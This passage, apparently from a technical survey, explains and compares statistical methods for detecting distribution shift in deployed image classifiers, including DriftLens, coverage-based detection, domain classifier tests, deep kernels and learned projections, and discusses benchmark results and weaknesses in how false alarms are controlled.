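MMD compares every pair of embeddings. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, avoid this by summarising each sample with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Their method, DriftLens, then computes the Fréchet distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances:

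distance = ‖μ_reference − μ_window‖² + trace(Σ_reference + Σ_window − 2(Σ_reference Σ_window)^(1/2)).

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference sample, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.5 in the window, the distance is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

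With several features, the distance also responds to changes in their correlations. In the earlier example of two features that switch from always agreeing to always disagreeing, each feature keeps its mean and variance, but the distance is 1. The distance is zero for any shift that preserves all means and covariances, such as a change in skewness or a dependence that appears only when three features are considered together. Greco and colleagues list the restriction to means and covariances as a limitation of the method.

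The monitor works as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of the training data and fit PCA to them. Most of the experiments keep 150 components.
2. Store the mean and covariance of the reduced embeddings.
3. Draw 10,000 windows at random from held-out data, each as large as the windows in use, and compute their distances from the stored summary.
4. Discard the largest 1% of these distances and use the largest remaining one as the threshold.
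5. For each new window, apply the stored PCA, compute the distance and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

The distance is above zero even for an unchanged window because a covariance matrix estimated from a limited number of images is noisy. The simulated windows contain the same kind of noise, so the threshold allows for it. If the held-out data represent normal operation well, about 1% of unchanged windows should trigger an alarm.

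Step 1 needs PCA because a window of m images cannot determine a full covariance matrix in more than m dimensions. For windows of 100, this limits the monitor to about 100 components. DriftLens also computes a separate distance for each predicted class, which shows the classes where the change is concentrated. With ten classes, a window of 100 has about ten images per class, so each class's distance can use only about ten components. If the ten class thresholds and the whole-window threshold each allow 1% false alarms, together they could allow up to 11%, so an alarm from a single class is weaker evidence than an alarm from the whole window.

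Greco and colleagues tested 17 combinations of classifier and data, covering text, images and audio. In a typical case, they trained a news classifier on three topics and then mixed in articles on a fourth. Shifted windows usually contained 5% to 20% new material. They scored each detector by the harmonic mean of the share of unshifted windows without an alarm and the average share of shifted windows with one, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores zero.

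DriftLens had the best score in 15 of the 17 cases. On the larger datasets it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.57 for MMD and 0.56 for KS tests. On the smaller ones it averaged 0.92, compared with 0.69 for MMD and 0.42 for KS tests. It took at most 0.2 seconds per window, even with 500,000 reference inputs.

The comparison may overstate the advantage of the Fréchet distance itself. The competing tests compared new embeddings directly with embeddings of the classifier's training data, so they may have detected the network's greater confidence on its training inputs instead of a shift. DriftLens also takes its reference summary from training data, but it sets its threshold using held-out data, which accounts for the difference. In one image experiment, KS tests gave many false alarms, especially with larger windows, which fits this explanation. Giving every method a held-out reference sample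 would separate the effect of the distance from that of the threshold.

The windows also had nearly equal numbers of inputs per class. In real use, class proportions vary, and the mean embedding varies with them. If the threshold is set using only balanced windows, ordinary variation in class proportions could exceed it.

Embeddings can shift even when the data comes from the domain the model was trained for. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each recording's embedding lay from those of genuine and fake reference recordings, scaling the distance by the spread of the reference data. The embeddings of genuine recordings sometimes moved away from the training reference, which raised alert rates even in the detector's training domain. *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*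 (Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues) proposes a test that uses a performance criterion to set its boundary in embedding space, so that it responds to shifts that affect the model.

### Coverage-based detection

Bar-Shalom and colleagues reduce each input to one number, the classifier's confidence. They define it as 1 minus the entropy of the softmax outputs, where

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

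Confidence is 1 when a single class has all the probability, and it falls as the probability spreads across classes. The method builds on selective prediction, in which a classifier predicts only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs for which it would predict. If the inputs become less like the training data, confidence usually drops, and so does the coverage at each threshold.

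Before deployment, the method prepares ten thresholds from the reference sample:

1. Choose ten target coverages, evenly spaced from 10% to just below 100%.
2. For each target, search the sorted reference confidences for a suitable threshold.
3. At each step of the search, count the reference images that pass the threshold and compute a lower bound on the true coverage. The bound is the lowest true coverage at which a still higher count would have a probability of at least δ/k, where δ is 0.01 and k is the number of search steps.
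4. Keep the threshold whose bound is closest to the target.

For a given target, the probability that any bound in the search exceeds the true coverage is below 1%. With 1,000 reference images, the search takes ten steps, so each bound has an error probability of 0.001. For a bound of 50%, the threshold must pass about 549 of the 1,000 images. With 49,000 reference images, the sampling error is smaller, so passing 50.7% is enough.

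For each new window, the detector measures coverage at all ten thresholds and averages the shortfalls:

V = (1/10) × sum over thresholds of max(bound − window coverage, 0).

For example, suppose three thresholds have bounds of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the window's coverages are 22%, 40% and 72%, the shortfalls are 8, 10 and 0 percentage points, and V is 6 points. A t-test then determines whether V is far enough above zero to raise an alarm.

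V detects only drops in the model's confidence. If easy photographs of trucks fill the stream, coverage rises at every threshold and V stays at zero. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe a version with upper bounds for such cases, but did not observe a shift towards over-confidence in their experiments. Neither version detects a change from cats to ships that leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged.

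### Results on ImageNet

The experiments used three classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The detectors had 49,000 reference images, except MMD, which used at most 1,000. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, small adversarial changes to the pixels and two collections of unusual photographs. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for the ResNet50 classifier, averaged over the shifts and 15 random splits of the data.

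| Method | Window of 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based detection | 78 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| KS on softmax outputs | 61 | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| KS on embeddings | 72 | 81 | 76 | 86 |
| MMD on softmax outputs | 54 | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| MMD on embeddings | 75 | 87 | 83 | 83 |

The coverage-based detector clearly outperformed the KS test on softmax outputs with small windows, but the KS test caught up by a window size of 1,000. The number of classes probably explains part of the difference. With 1,000 classes, the KS tests on the individual probabilities must be corrected for multiple testing. At level 0.05 and a window of 50, each corrected test needs a gap of about 0.33 between the two distribution functions to detect a shift, while a single test would need 0.19. With a window of 1,000, the corrected test needs a gap of only 0.07. A classifier with ten classes needs a much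 weaker correction, so the coverage-based detector may have less of an advantage in the running example.

Using several thresholds also helped. The coverage-based detector performed relatively poorly with one target coverage instead of ten. A t-test on average entropy, which uses the same confidence measure, reached only 74% with windows of 50.

The averages hide large differences between shifts. A slight zoom-out lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 1.8 points. On this shift, the coverage-based detector reached 81% with windows of 50 and the KS test on softmax outputs reached 61%, but with windows of 200 the KS test reached 91% and the coverage-based detector 76%. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs outside the classifier's classes, MMD on embeddings reached 96% with only ten images, while the coverage-based detector reached 61%, so the embeddings contained evidence of the shift that the classifier's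 confidence scores had lost.

The detector is also fast because it stores only ten thresholds and their bounds. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured 0.00047 seconds per detection, compared with 95.3 seconds for the KS test on softmax outputs, using a simulated reference sample of one million and windows of ten.

Much of that difference is avoidable. The KS test was slow because it processed the full reference sample for every window. A team could instead sort the reference values once and look up only the positions of the new ones. For windows of ten, it could also use 1,000 of the million reference inputs, which would raise the gap needed for an alarm by only about 0.5%. A large reference sample becomes useful when the windows are large too.

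### The t-test and false alarms

The t-test in the coverage-based detector uses one value for each combination of input and threshold. With ten thresholds, a window of 50 inputs provides 500 values, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues argue that this is enough for their average to be nearly normal. But a t-test also assumes that the values are independent, and the ten values for each input are all computed from the same confidence. An input that passes a strict threshold also passes every looser one, so the window contains only 50 independent observations.

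For an unchanged input, the share of the ten thresholds it passes has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the average over 50 inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.32/√50 = 0.045. The t-test treats the 500 values as independent and estimates this standard deviation as about 0.43/√500 = 0.019. At level 0.05, it therefore raises an alarm once V exceeds roughly 0.031, which is well within the ordinary variation of 0.045.

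The null hypothesis V = 0 is also too strict, because the bounds allow for sampling error in the reference sample but not in the window. If 50.7% of unchanged images pass a threshold whose bound is 50%, coverage falls below the bound in about 40% of windows of 50. V cannot be negative, so surpluses at some thresholds do not offset shortfalls at others.

These numbers imply that the t-test at level 0.05 would raise an alarm for at least about a fifth of unchanged windows of 50 images when the reference set has 49,000 images. The rate depends on the sizes of both samples, so a team cannot correct it by dividing the significance level by a fixed number.

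A detector can have this problem and still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the windows. Dividing every p-value by ten would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but trigger many more alarms at a threshold of 0.05. A detector could even reach an AUROC of 100% while raising an alarm for every window.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report an error rate at a fixed operating point. They count unshifted windows as the positive class, so their "false positives" are shifted windows that the detector misses. With windows of 50 samples and a threshold that lets 95% of unshifted windows pass, the coverage-based detector misses 17% of shifted windows and the KS test on softmax outputs misses 27%. So V is a useful statistic if its threshold is right. But this threshold comes from the scores of the test windows, not from the rule p < 0.05, and they do not report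 the false alarm rate under that rule.

A team can keep V and replace the t-test. One option is to compute V for many windows drawn from held-out images and use the 95th percentile as the threshold, much as DriftLens does. The detector stays fast because it has to store only one more number. A permutation test is also practical with a reference sample of 1,000. The team shuffles the confidences of all 1,100 images, recomputes the thresholds and bounds from the 1,000 assigned to the reference sample, and calculates V for the other 100. This test keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level, and the classifier has to process each image only once.

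## Reductions trained to separate the two samples

A fixed reduction misses any shift that leaves its features unchanged. A team can instead train the reduction to pick up whatever distinguishes the window's images from the reference images. But the test then needs images that weren't used for training, which leaves fewer for each.

### The domain classifier test

A domain classifier is a classifier that a team trains to tell reference images from window images. It is separate from the deployed model, which sorts cats from trucks. If nothing has changed, no classifier can beat guessing on new images, so a held-out accuracy well above 50% is evidence of a shift. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

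1. Take equally many images from each sample, and label the reference images 0 and the window images 1.
2. Split the labelled images at random into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Raise an alarm if that accuracy is too high to be a result of guessing.

The two samples must be the same size because, with 1,000 reference images and 100 window images, a classifier that always predicted "reference" would be right 91% of the time.

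The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the size of the shift, measured as total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. If the true accuracy on balanced data is a, the total variation is at least 2a − 1. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. A true accuracy of 60% would mean a total variation of at least 20%. But if the classifier gets 60 of 100 answers right, the 95% lower confidence limit for its true accuracy is only about 51%, which lowers the bound to about 3%.

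### Why the test needs images the classifier has not seen

If the team skips the split and measures accuracy on the training images, the test raises an alarm for every window, even if nothing has changed. A linear classifier can separate almost any 200 points in 3,072 dimensions, however the team labels them, so it can reach 100% accuracy on 100 reference images and 100 window images. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) calls this problem double dipping.

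Shuffling the labels after training does not help, because the classifier has already fitted the real ones. Retraining it for every shuffle keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, but here the classifier also reaches 100% accuracy on every shuffled labelling, so the p-value is always 1 and the test never detects a shift.

If the team splits the data, the classifier is already fixed when it is applied to the held-out images. The test's usual guarantees then apply, as they would for any reduction the team chose in advance.

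### What the split costs

Suppose the team splits the window in half and does the same with an equal number of reference images. A window of 100 images then leaves 100 held-out images for the test, 50 from the window and 50 from the reference set. A window of 10 leaves 10 held-out images, five from each.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab assume that, if nothing has changed, the number of correct answers is binomial with probability 1/2. The table gives the number needed for an alarm at level 0.05. A one-sided test counts only high accuracy as evidence of a shift, while a two-sided test also counts accuracy far below 50%.

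| Window | Held-out images | Correct answers needed, one-sided | Two-sided | True accuracy needed for 80% power, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 92% |
| 100 | 100 | 59 | 61 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 527 | 532 | 54% |

The one-sided version suits this task because training aims for accuracy above 50%. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) trains a scoring function on one part of the data and tests it on the other. It also uses a one-sided test, because a two-sided test would ignore the known direction and need a stricter threshold.

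For large test sets, Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power at level 0.05 as

power ≈ Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, n is the number of held-out images and ε is the true accuracy minus 1/2. More training images tend to raise ε but leave a smaller n. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences than a simple one, but it needs more of the data for training.

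The binomial threshold can also reduce the test's power. Suppose 20% of the incoming photographs are darker than anything in the reference sample, and training has produced the ideal rule, which classifies only those dark images as "window". The rule gets all 50 held-out reference images right, so it needs nine dark images among the 50 from the window to reach 59. About 69% of windows contain that many. If nothing had changed, the rule would get exactly 50 right every time, so the binomial distribution greatly overstates the chance variation. A permutation test on the same predictions needs only five dark images, which 98% of windows contain.

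### Scores instead of decisions

A classifier usually computes a probability f(x) that image x came from the window, and accuracy records only whether f(x) is above or below 1/2. An image with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains what this loses. If f(x) is the true probability and the training part is balanced, then

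Q's density at x / P's density at x = f(x) / (1 − f(x)).

The ratio is 1.04 for the first image and 99 for the second. The most powerful test between two known distributions multiplies these ratios over the whole sample, so good probability estimates bring a test closer to the best possible one.

The simplest score test compares the average scores of the held-out window images and the held-out reference images. If the scores are normally distributed and differ slightly in mean, a test on accuracy needs about 1.6 (π/2) times as many held-out images to reach the same power.

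Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analysed the whole procedure for two normal distributions with the same known covariance. They compared a test based on the accuracy of a linear classifier, trained on half of the data, with the best possible test for a worst-case shift in the mean. The required sample size grows at the same rate for both, so the classifier needs more data only by a constant factor. Their formula for small shifts in many dimensions gives a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5, but it mistakenly doubles the variance of the accuracy. With the correct variance, the factor is √π, or about 1.8. Splitting the data contributes √2, and using hard decisions contributes √(π/2).

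With scores, the team can also use all of its reference images, since a permutation test on average scores doesn't need samples of equal size. With 50 images on each side, the standard error of the difference in averages is 0.20 standard deviations of the score. With 500 held-out reference images it is 0.148, and the 50 window images account for nearly all of the remaining uncertainty, so even an unlimited number of reference images would only reduce it to 0.141.

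### Deep kernels

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train the kernel of an MMD test instead of a classifier. A neural network φ maps each input to features, and the kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y).

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and ε is a small number between 0 and 1. Two images count as very similar only if both their features and their raw inputs are close. An ordinary Gaussian kernel uses one distance scale everywhere, while this one can be sensitive to small differences among dark images, say, and only to larger ones among bright images. Because ε is above zero, MMD stays positive for every shift, even if training produces useless features.

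Training should not simply maximise MMD. Multiplying the kernel by 100 would multiply MMD² by 100 as well, but it would leave the test unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore maximise a signal-to-noise ratio:

J = MMD² / σ,

where σ/√n is approximately the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate when the distributions differ and each sample has n inputs. They derive J from the approximate power,

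power ≈ Φ(√n · J − r / (√n · σ)),

where r is the alarm threshold for n times the estimate. As n grows, r settles down to a constant and the first term dominates, so the kernel with the largest J has nearly the highest power. With small windows the second term still matters, and the criterion is less accurate.

The team estimates J on the training halves and adjusts the network to increase it, then fixes the kernel and runs an ordinary permutation test on the held-out halves.

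Classifier tests are special cases of MMD. If the kernel is f(x) · f(y), where f is the classifier's score, MMD equals the difference between the two distributions' average scores. If the kernel is 1/4 when both scores are on one chosen side of the decision boundary and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the distance of the accuracy from 1/2. Both kernels use a single feature, which the training half fully determines. With a deep kernel, the training half determines only the representation, so the held-out half can still influence which differences in that representation count.

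Liu and colleagues separated the effects of the kernel and the training criterion on four datasets. With the usual classifier loss, average power was 55% for tests based on accuracy and 66% for tests based on scores. Training the scores to maximise J raised power to 70%, and also using the full deep kernel raised it to 76%. The full deep kernel reached only 60% with the classifier loss, so it improved on the scores only when trained to maximise J.

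Their 2020 results strongly supported learned kernels. With samples of 200, the deep kernel distinguished real handwritten digits from the output of an image generator in 56% of tests, compared with 23% for classifier scores and 19% for a Gaussian kernel with a trained bandwidth. With samples of 400, the rates rose to over 99% for the deep kernel, 71% for classifier scores and 36% for the Gaussian kernel.

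They also compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect new test images in the same way. The deep kernel detected the difference in 74% of tests, classifier scores in 53% and the Gaussian kernel in 32%. These tests used 1,000 images from each collection for training and 1,031 for testing, about twenty times the window in the running example.

### Learned projections

Another approach is to learn a few directions in the input space. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (Hu and Lin, 2026) chooses them with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the toy brightness data, the Wasserstein distance between the reference sample (3, 4, 5, 6, 7) and the window (9, 10) is 4.5, which equals the difference in means because all the probability moves upward.

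The Wasserstein distance is very hard to estimate from samples in many dimensions. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging one-dimensional Wasserstein distances over random directions. But averaging can dilute a shift that lies along one direction. If the mean moves by a distance of 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance along a random direction is only 0.014, compared with 1 along the direction of the shift.

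Hu and Lin look for that best direction as follows:

1. Split each sample into two halves.
2. On the first halves, find k directions that make the Wasserstein distance between the projected samples as large as possible. A penalty favours directions that involve few coordinates.
3. Train a small neural network on the k projected values so that its average output differs as much as possible between the samples.
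4. On the second halves, compute the difference in average output.
5. Repeat for nine combinations of k and the penalty, remove the correlations between the nine results, and divide by their standard deviations.
6. Raise an alarm if the largest result, ignoring sign, exceeds the threshold for the largest of nine independent standard normal values.

At level 0.05 that threshold is about 2.77, compared with 1.96 for a single result. The test needs no shuffling, but the threshold is exact only in large samples. With 250 inputs per sample, a variant with a stricter limit on the number of coordinates gave false alarms 5.8% of the time on normal data and 7.0% on other data.

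The table shows power in simulations with 250 inputs per sample and 500 dimensions.

| What changes | Neural Wasserstein | MMD, median rule | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, mostly of one coordinate | 68% | 34% | 12% |
| Variances, mostly of one coordinate | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Shape of five coordinates, with equal means and variances | 99.8% | 8% | 9% |
| Only the dependence between 60 coordinates | 100% | 5% | 6% |

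The deep kernel's power was between 88% and 100% on the last three changes in 60 dimensions, so it fails here because of many dimensions combined with few inputs.

The comparison leaves out separate tests on each coordinate. The first change moves one mean by 0.64 standard deviations, and by the formula given earlier, KS tests with a Bonferroni correction would detect this almost 90% of the time. The last row is stronger evidence for learned projections, because the change there leaves each coordinate's distribution the same and separate tests have no power to detect it.

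Learned tests can still need many samples when the data are complicated. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that for data near a low-dimensional surface, the error bound of a neural-network test depends mainly on the intrinsic dimension. It cites estimates of 11 to 23 for CIFAR-10, far below the 3,072 input values in each image. Yet for moderately smooth densities, halving the bound on the probability of a missed shift takes about 45 times as many images at dimension 11 and 2,900 times as many at dimension 23. Actual tests may do better than this bound.

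### Keeping only well-estimated directions

The spectral test of Cui and colleagues, described earlier, compares the samples only along the leading directions of MMD. It derives these directions from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between all pairs of images in the pooled samples. Each eigenvector defines a function of the image.

Like PCA on the pooled images, this step ignores the sample labels, so a team that fixes the number of directions beforehand doesn't need to split the data. This makes the method attractive for small windows. In one simulation with 1,000 dimensions, a tenth of the coordinates became less variable and their means moved slightly. With 100 reference inputs and a window of 10, a test on the leading direction had 99.9% power, compared with 10.5% for ordinary MMD and 91.0% for MMDAgg, which combines several bandwidths.

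The same test rarely detects some other shifts. When each sample had 100 inputs and only the means of a tenth of the coordinates shifted, it raised an alarm just 4.4% to 5.5% of the time. The leading direction probably measures little more than an input's distance from the rest of the data, which changes with total variance but barely changes with a modest shift in the means.

Choosing the number of directions from data solves this problem but again requires training data. Cui and colleagues choose the number that maximises the estimated MMD signal divided by its chance variation. This version had a power of 84% to 100% for the same shift in means, but it received twice as much data as the other tests, with half reserved for choosing the number. When one direction was enough, the version with a fixed number usually did at least as well.

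### Reducing the cost of the split

Cross-fitting lets the test use every image. The team trains one classifier on each half and uses it to score the other half, so all 100 window images receive a held-out score. The scores are no longer independent, because each half is used to train the classifier that scores the other. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* therefore requires the training procedure to be stable, meaning roughly that changing one training image barely changes the classifier. A team that repeats the cross-fitting for every shuffle doesn't need this condition, but with 999 shuffles it has to train 2,000 classifiers.

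Splitting the data several times reduces the influence of one unlucky split. Hu and Lin combine the p-values from several random splits, for example with a Bonferroni correction. They found that this could raise power substantially, with little further gain after five splits. Splitting the data into equal halves worked best overall in their simulations. Liu and colleagues' theory suggests that the share of data used for training should fall as samples grow, but it doesn't give the constant needed to calculate that share.

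If a shift lasts for several windows, the team can train on one window and test on the next. The test then uses all 100 new images, but the result is delayed. English and colleagues also mention learning features on auxiliary data, or using selective inference, which corrects the threshold to account for choosing the kernel on the test data.

Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LOTTERY*, learn only from the reference sample, which they divide into three parts. They use the first part to build scores of how unusual an image is, such as its distance from the mean or from its nearest neighbours. They use the second to standardise the scores and give more weight to those that are stable but respond to small changes in the images. They then compare the third part with the complete window in a permutation test.

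They compared this method with others on photographs that an attacker had altered slightly to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. All tests used the classifier's embeddings and 100 reference images. The table gives each test's power.

| Test | What it learns from | Window of 4 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTTERY | Reference sample | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD, median rule | Nothing | 52% | 95% | 99% |
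| Deep kernel | Part of both samples | 21% | 56% | 66% |
| Domain classifier scores | Part of both samples | 7% | 29% | 46% |

The embeddings already separated the altered images well, so training the tests used up half of a tiny window for little benefit. In a harder example, two-dimensional data formed nine clusters and the shift changed only the clusters' shapes. With 4,000 reference points and a window of 80, LOTTERY had a power of 90%, the deep kernel 9% and the domain classifier 5%. MMD with the median rule had a power of 6%, so here a fixed kernel was no better than a trained one.

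LOTTERY has little power when reference data is scarce. On the same clusters, with a window of 50, its power was 8% with 100 reference points and 73% with 1,000. It detects a shift only through the averages of its scores, so it can miss a shift that makes some images more typical and others less.

### Compared with a fixed reduction

The earlier Gaussian example shows when training is worthwhile. One of its 3,072 independent coordinates moves by one standard deviation, and MMD on all coordinates detects that shift in 31% of windows of 100.

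Suppose the team trains a linear classifier on half of each sample, and it scores inputs along the line between the two training means. Chance differences between those means in the other 3,071 coordinates add up to far more than the real shift, so projecting onto this line keeps only about 1.5% of the squared shift. A test on the held-out halves has about 20% power, less than MMD achieves without training. Reaching 80% power would take a window of about 390, compared with 250 for MMD.

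A classifier restricted to one coordinate does much better. In the training half, the means of the shifted coordinate differ by about 6.7 standard errors, while chance differences in the others rarely exceed 4.5. So the classifier almost always picks the right coordinate, and the held-out test has over 99% power. But if the same shift were spread evenly over all coordinates, this classifier would be nearly useless. A learned reduction can adapt to unforeseen shifts, but with small windows it adapts well only to the kinds of shift that its design favours.

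Classifiers learn more easily from a smaller representation. If the team first reduces the inputs to 32 coordinates that include the one that shifted, even the linear classifier has over 99% power. Lu and colleagues take this approach to compare road tests of self-driving cars. They train the domain classifier on embeddings of driving scenarios instead of raw recordings, so it can find only differences that the embeddings preserve.

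A learned test also requires more computation, because it trains at least one new model per window, while a fixed reduction only processes each new image once. In the running example, a practical arrangement is to test every window of 100 images with a fixed reduction and to train a domain classifier or deep kernel on the last ten windows together. The learned test then has 1,000 recent images to divide between training and testing, but it responds more slowly to a sudden shift.

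## What the comparisons found

Several studies have compared these reductions and tests on the same images. Most later work builds on the benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues published in its final form in 2019.

### The 2019 benchmark

The benchmark uses CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. Rabanser and colleagues fitted each reduction on 40,000 or 50,000 training images and kept 10,000 other images as the reference. They drew windows of 10 to 10,000 images from a further 10,000, to which they applied ten kinds of shift:

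- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (pixel values run from 0 to 255)
- small, medium or large combinations of rotation, displacement and zoom
- slight adversarial changes to the pixels
- removal of some or all images of one class
- medium image changes to half of the images, together with removal of a class
- windows that contain only one class, with medium image changes to some of the images

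Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and every setting was tested on five random splits of the held-out images. The significance level was 0.05. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected, averaged over all kinds of shift, all fractions of images affected and both image collections. MMD was tested on at most 1,000 inputs because of the computing resources it needs.

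| Reduction and test | Window of 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| KS on 32 principal components | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| KS after random projection | 15 | 27 | 55 | 68 |
| KS after an untrained autoencoder | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| KS on softmax outputs | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| MMD on 32 principal components | 15 | 38 | 55 | – |
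| MMD after an untrained autoencoder | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| MMD on softmax outputs | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

KS tests on softmax outputs did best at every window size except 10, where MMD after an untrained autoencoder was one point ahead. General-purpose compression barely helped KS tests. With 100 inputs, they scored 36% on both principal components and raw pixels, and less on random projections. Correcting for thousands of pixels raises the gap needed for an alarm only moderately, as the running example showed.

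MMD gained more from reduction. Its detection rate rose from 28% on raw pixels to 43% with an untrained autoencoder, but only to 38% with a trained one. On softmax outputs, MMD detected 35% and KS tests detected 47%, probably because a confident classifier's outputs cluster near 0 and 1, where MMD responds weakly.

Dimensionality reduction helps less as windows grow. With 1,000 inputs, MMD detected 61% of shifts on the untrained autoencoder's outputs and 55% on raw pixels. With 10,000 inputs, KS tests detected 79% on softmax outputs and 72% on raw pixels. Collecting more images often helped more than choosing a better reduction. KS tests on raw pixels detected more shifts with 1,000 inputs than any combination in the table did with 100.

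Pullu and colleagues reran three of these combinations in 2026: KS on raw pixels, KS after random projection, and MMD on raw pixels. Their detection rates differed from the originals by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points. The largest differences were for random projection, which detected about 41% of shifts at 1,000 inputs in the rerun, compared with 55% in the original, and this put it well behind raw pixels. They did not rerun the softmax outputs, the autoencoders or the domain classifier.

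### Shifts that stayed hard

The averages include both shifts that almost any test detects and shifts that almost no test detects. The next table gives detection rates, in percent, for the best reduction with each test.

| Shift | KS on softmax, 100 inputs | 1,000 | MMD after untrained autoencoder, 100 inputs | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Medium noise | 13 | 23 | 3 | 30 |
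| Strong noise | 63 | 87 | 70 | 100 |
| Small image change | 30 | 70 | 30 | 63 |
| Medium image change | 67 | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Large image change | 70 | 97 | 47 | 87 |
| Adversarial change | 43 | 83 | 27 | 40 |
| Class partly or wholly removed | 7 | 40 | 13 | 30 |
| Image change and class removal | 93 | 100 | 53 | 87 |
| One class only, with image change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even with 10,000 inputs, KS tests on softmax outputs detected weak noise only 10% of the time and medium noise 37% of the time. A classifier that works well on slightly noisy images gives them nearly the same outputs as clean images, so reducing the images to those outputs removes most of the difference the test needs to detect.

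The results for a missing class have a different cause, which is that removing images from one class may change its share too little for the test to detect. Removing a tenth, half or all of a class that makes up 10% of the images lowers its share by 0.9, 4.7 or 10 percentage points. With ten corrected KS tests and 10,000 reference images, an alarm requires a gap of 17 points for a window of 100 inputs, 7.9 points for 500 and 2.4 points for 10,000. If the classifier is accurate, the test should therefore detect none of the three removals with 100 inputs, only the complete removal with 500, and the two larger removals with 10,000, for detection rates of about 0%, 33% and 67%. The benchmark's rates were 7%, 33% and 70%.

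So the softmax outputs contain the evidence, but the KS test uses it poorly. If trucks make up 10% of the images, a window of 100 has only a 0.003% chance of containing none. A team worried about vanished classes could raise an alarm whenever the classifier assigns two or fewer of 100 images to some class. With ten equally common predicted classes, this rule would raise a false alarm in at most 2% of windows, and with an accurate classifier it would detect a missing class almost every time.

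Shifts that affect few images are also hard to detect. With 100 inputs, KS tests on softmax outputs detected 64% of shifts when the affected fraction was 100% and 25% when it was 10%. The 25% overstates how well the test detects small shifts, because it includes the two kinds in the last two rows of the table. Whatever the fraction, the window consists of a single class in one of these, and half of its images are already distorted in the other. The test detected these two kinds almost every time. Without them, the detection rate at 10% would be about a tenth or less. Changing 10% of the images moves a cumulative distribution by at most 10 percentage points, and the test needs a gap of 18 points in the running example.

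In the rerun, Pullu and colleagues found that larger windows were needed when noise affected fewer of the images. The median p-value of KS tests on raw pixels fell below 0.05 at a window of 50 inputs when noise affected every image, 200 when it affected half, and 10,000 when it affected a tenth. For rotation, displacement and zoom affecting a tenth of the images, no test's median p-value reached 0.05 at any window size tried.

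They also separate the two image collections, which the original averages combine. With 1,000 inputs, all three tests detected every combination of image change and class change on MNIST, but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. For class removal, MMD detected 60% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10. The tests rarely detected adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, with rates of 0% for both KS variants and 7% for MMD. A team that monitors photographs should expect lower detection rates than the combined averages.

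### Domain classifiers with better training

The domain classifier's poor result depended partly on how the researchers trained and used it. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed network of the 2019 benchmark with software that tries many types of model and combines the best ones. They gave it five minutes per test and still used half of each sample for training. They prove that minimising the ordinary squared error also maximises the ratio of the difference in average scores to its chance variation, so standard software needs no special training objective.

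| Test | Window of 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier of 2019, decisions | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Tuned classifier on pixels, decisions | 43 | 59 | 86 |
| Tuned classifier on pixels, scores | 46 | 67 | 87 |
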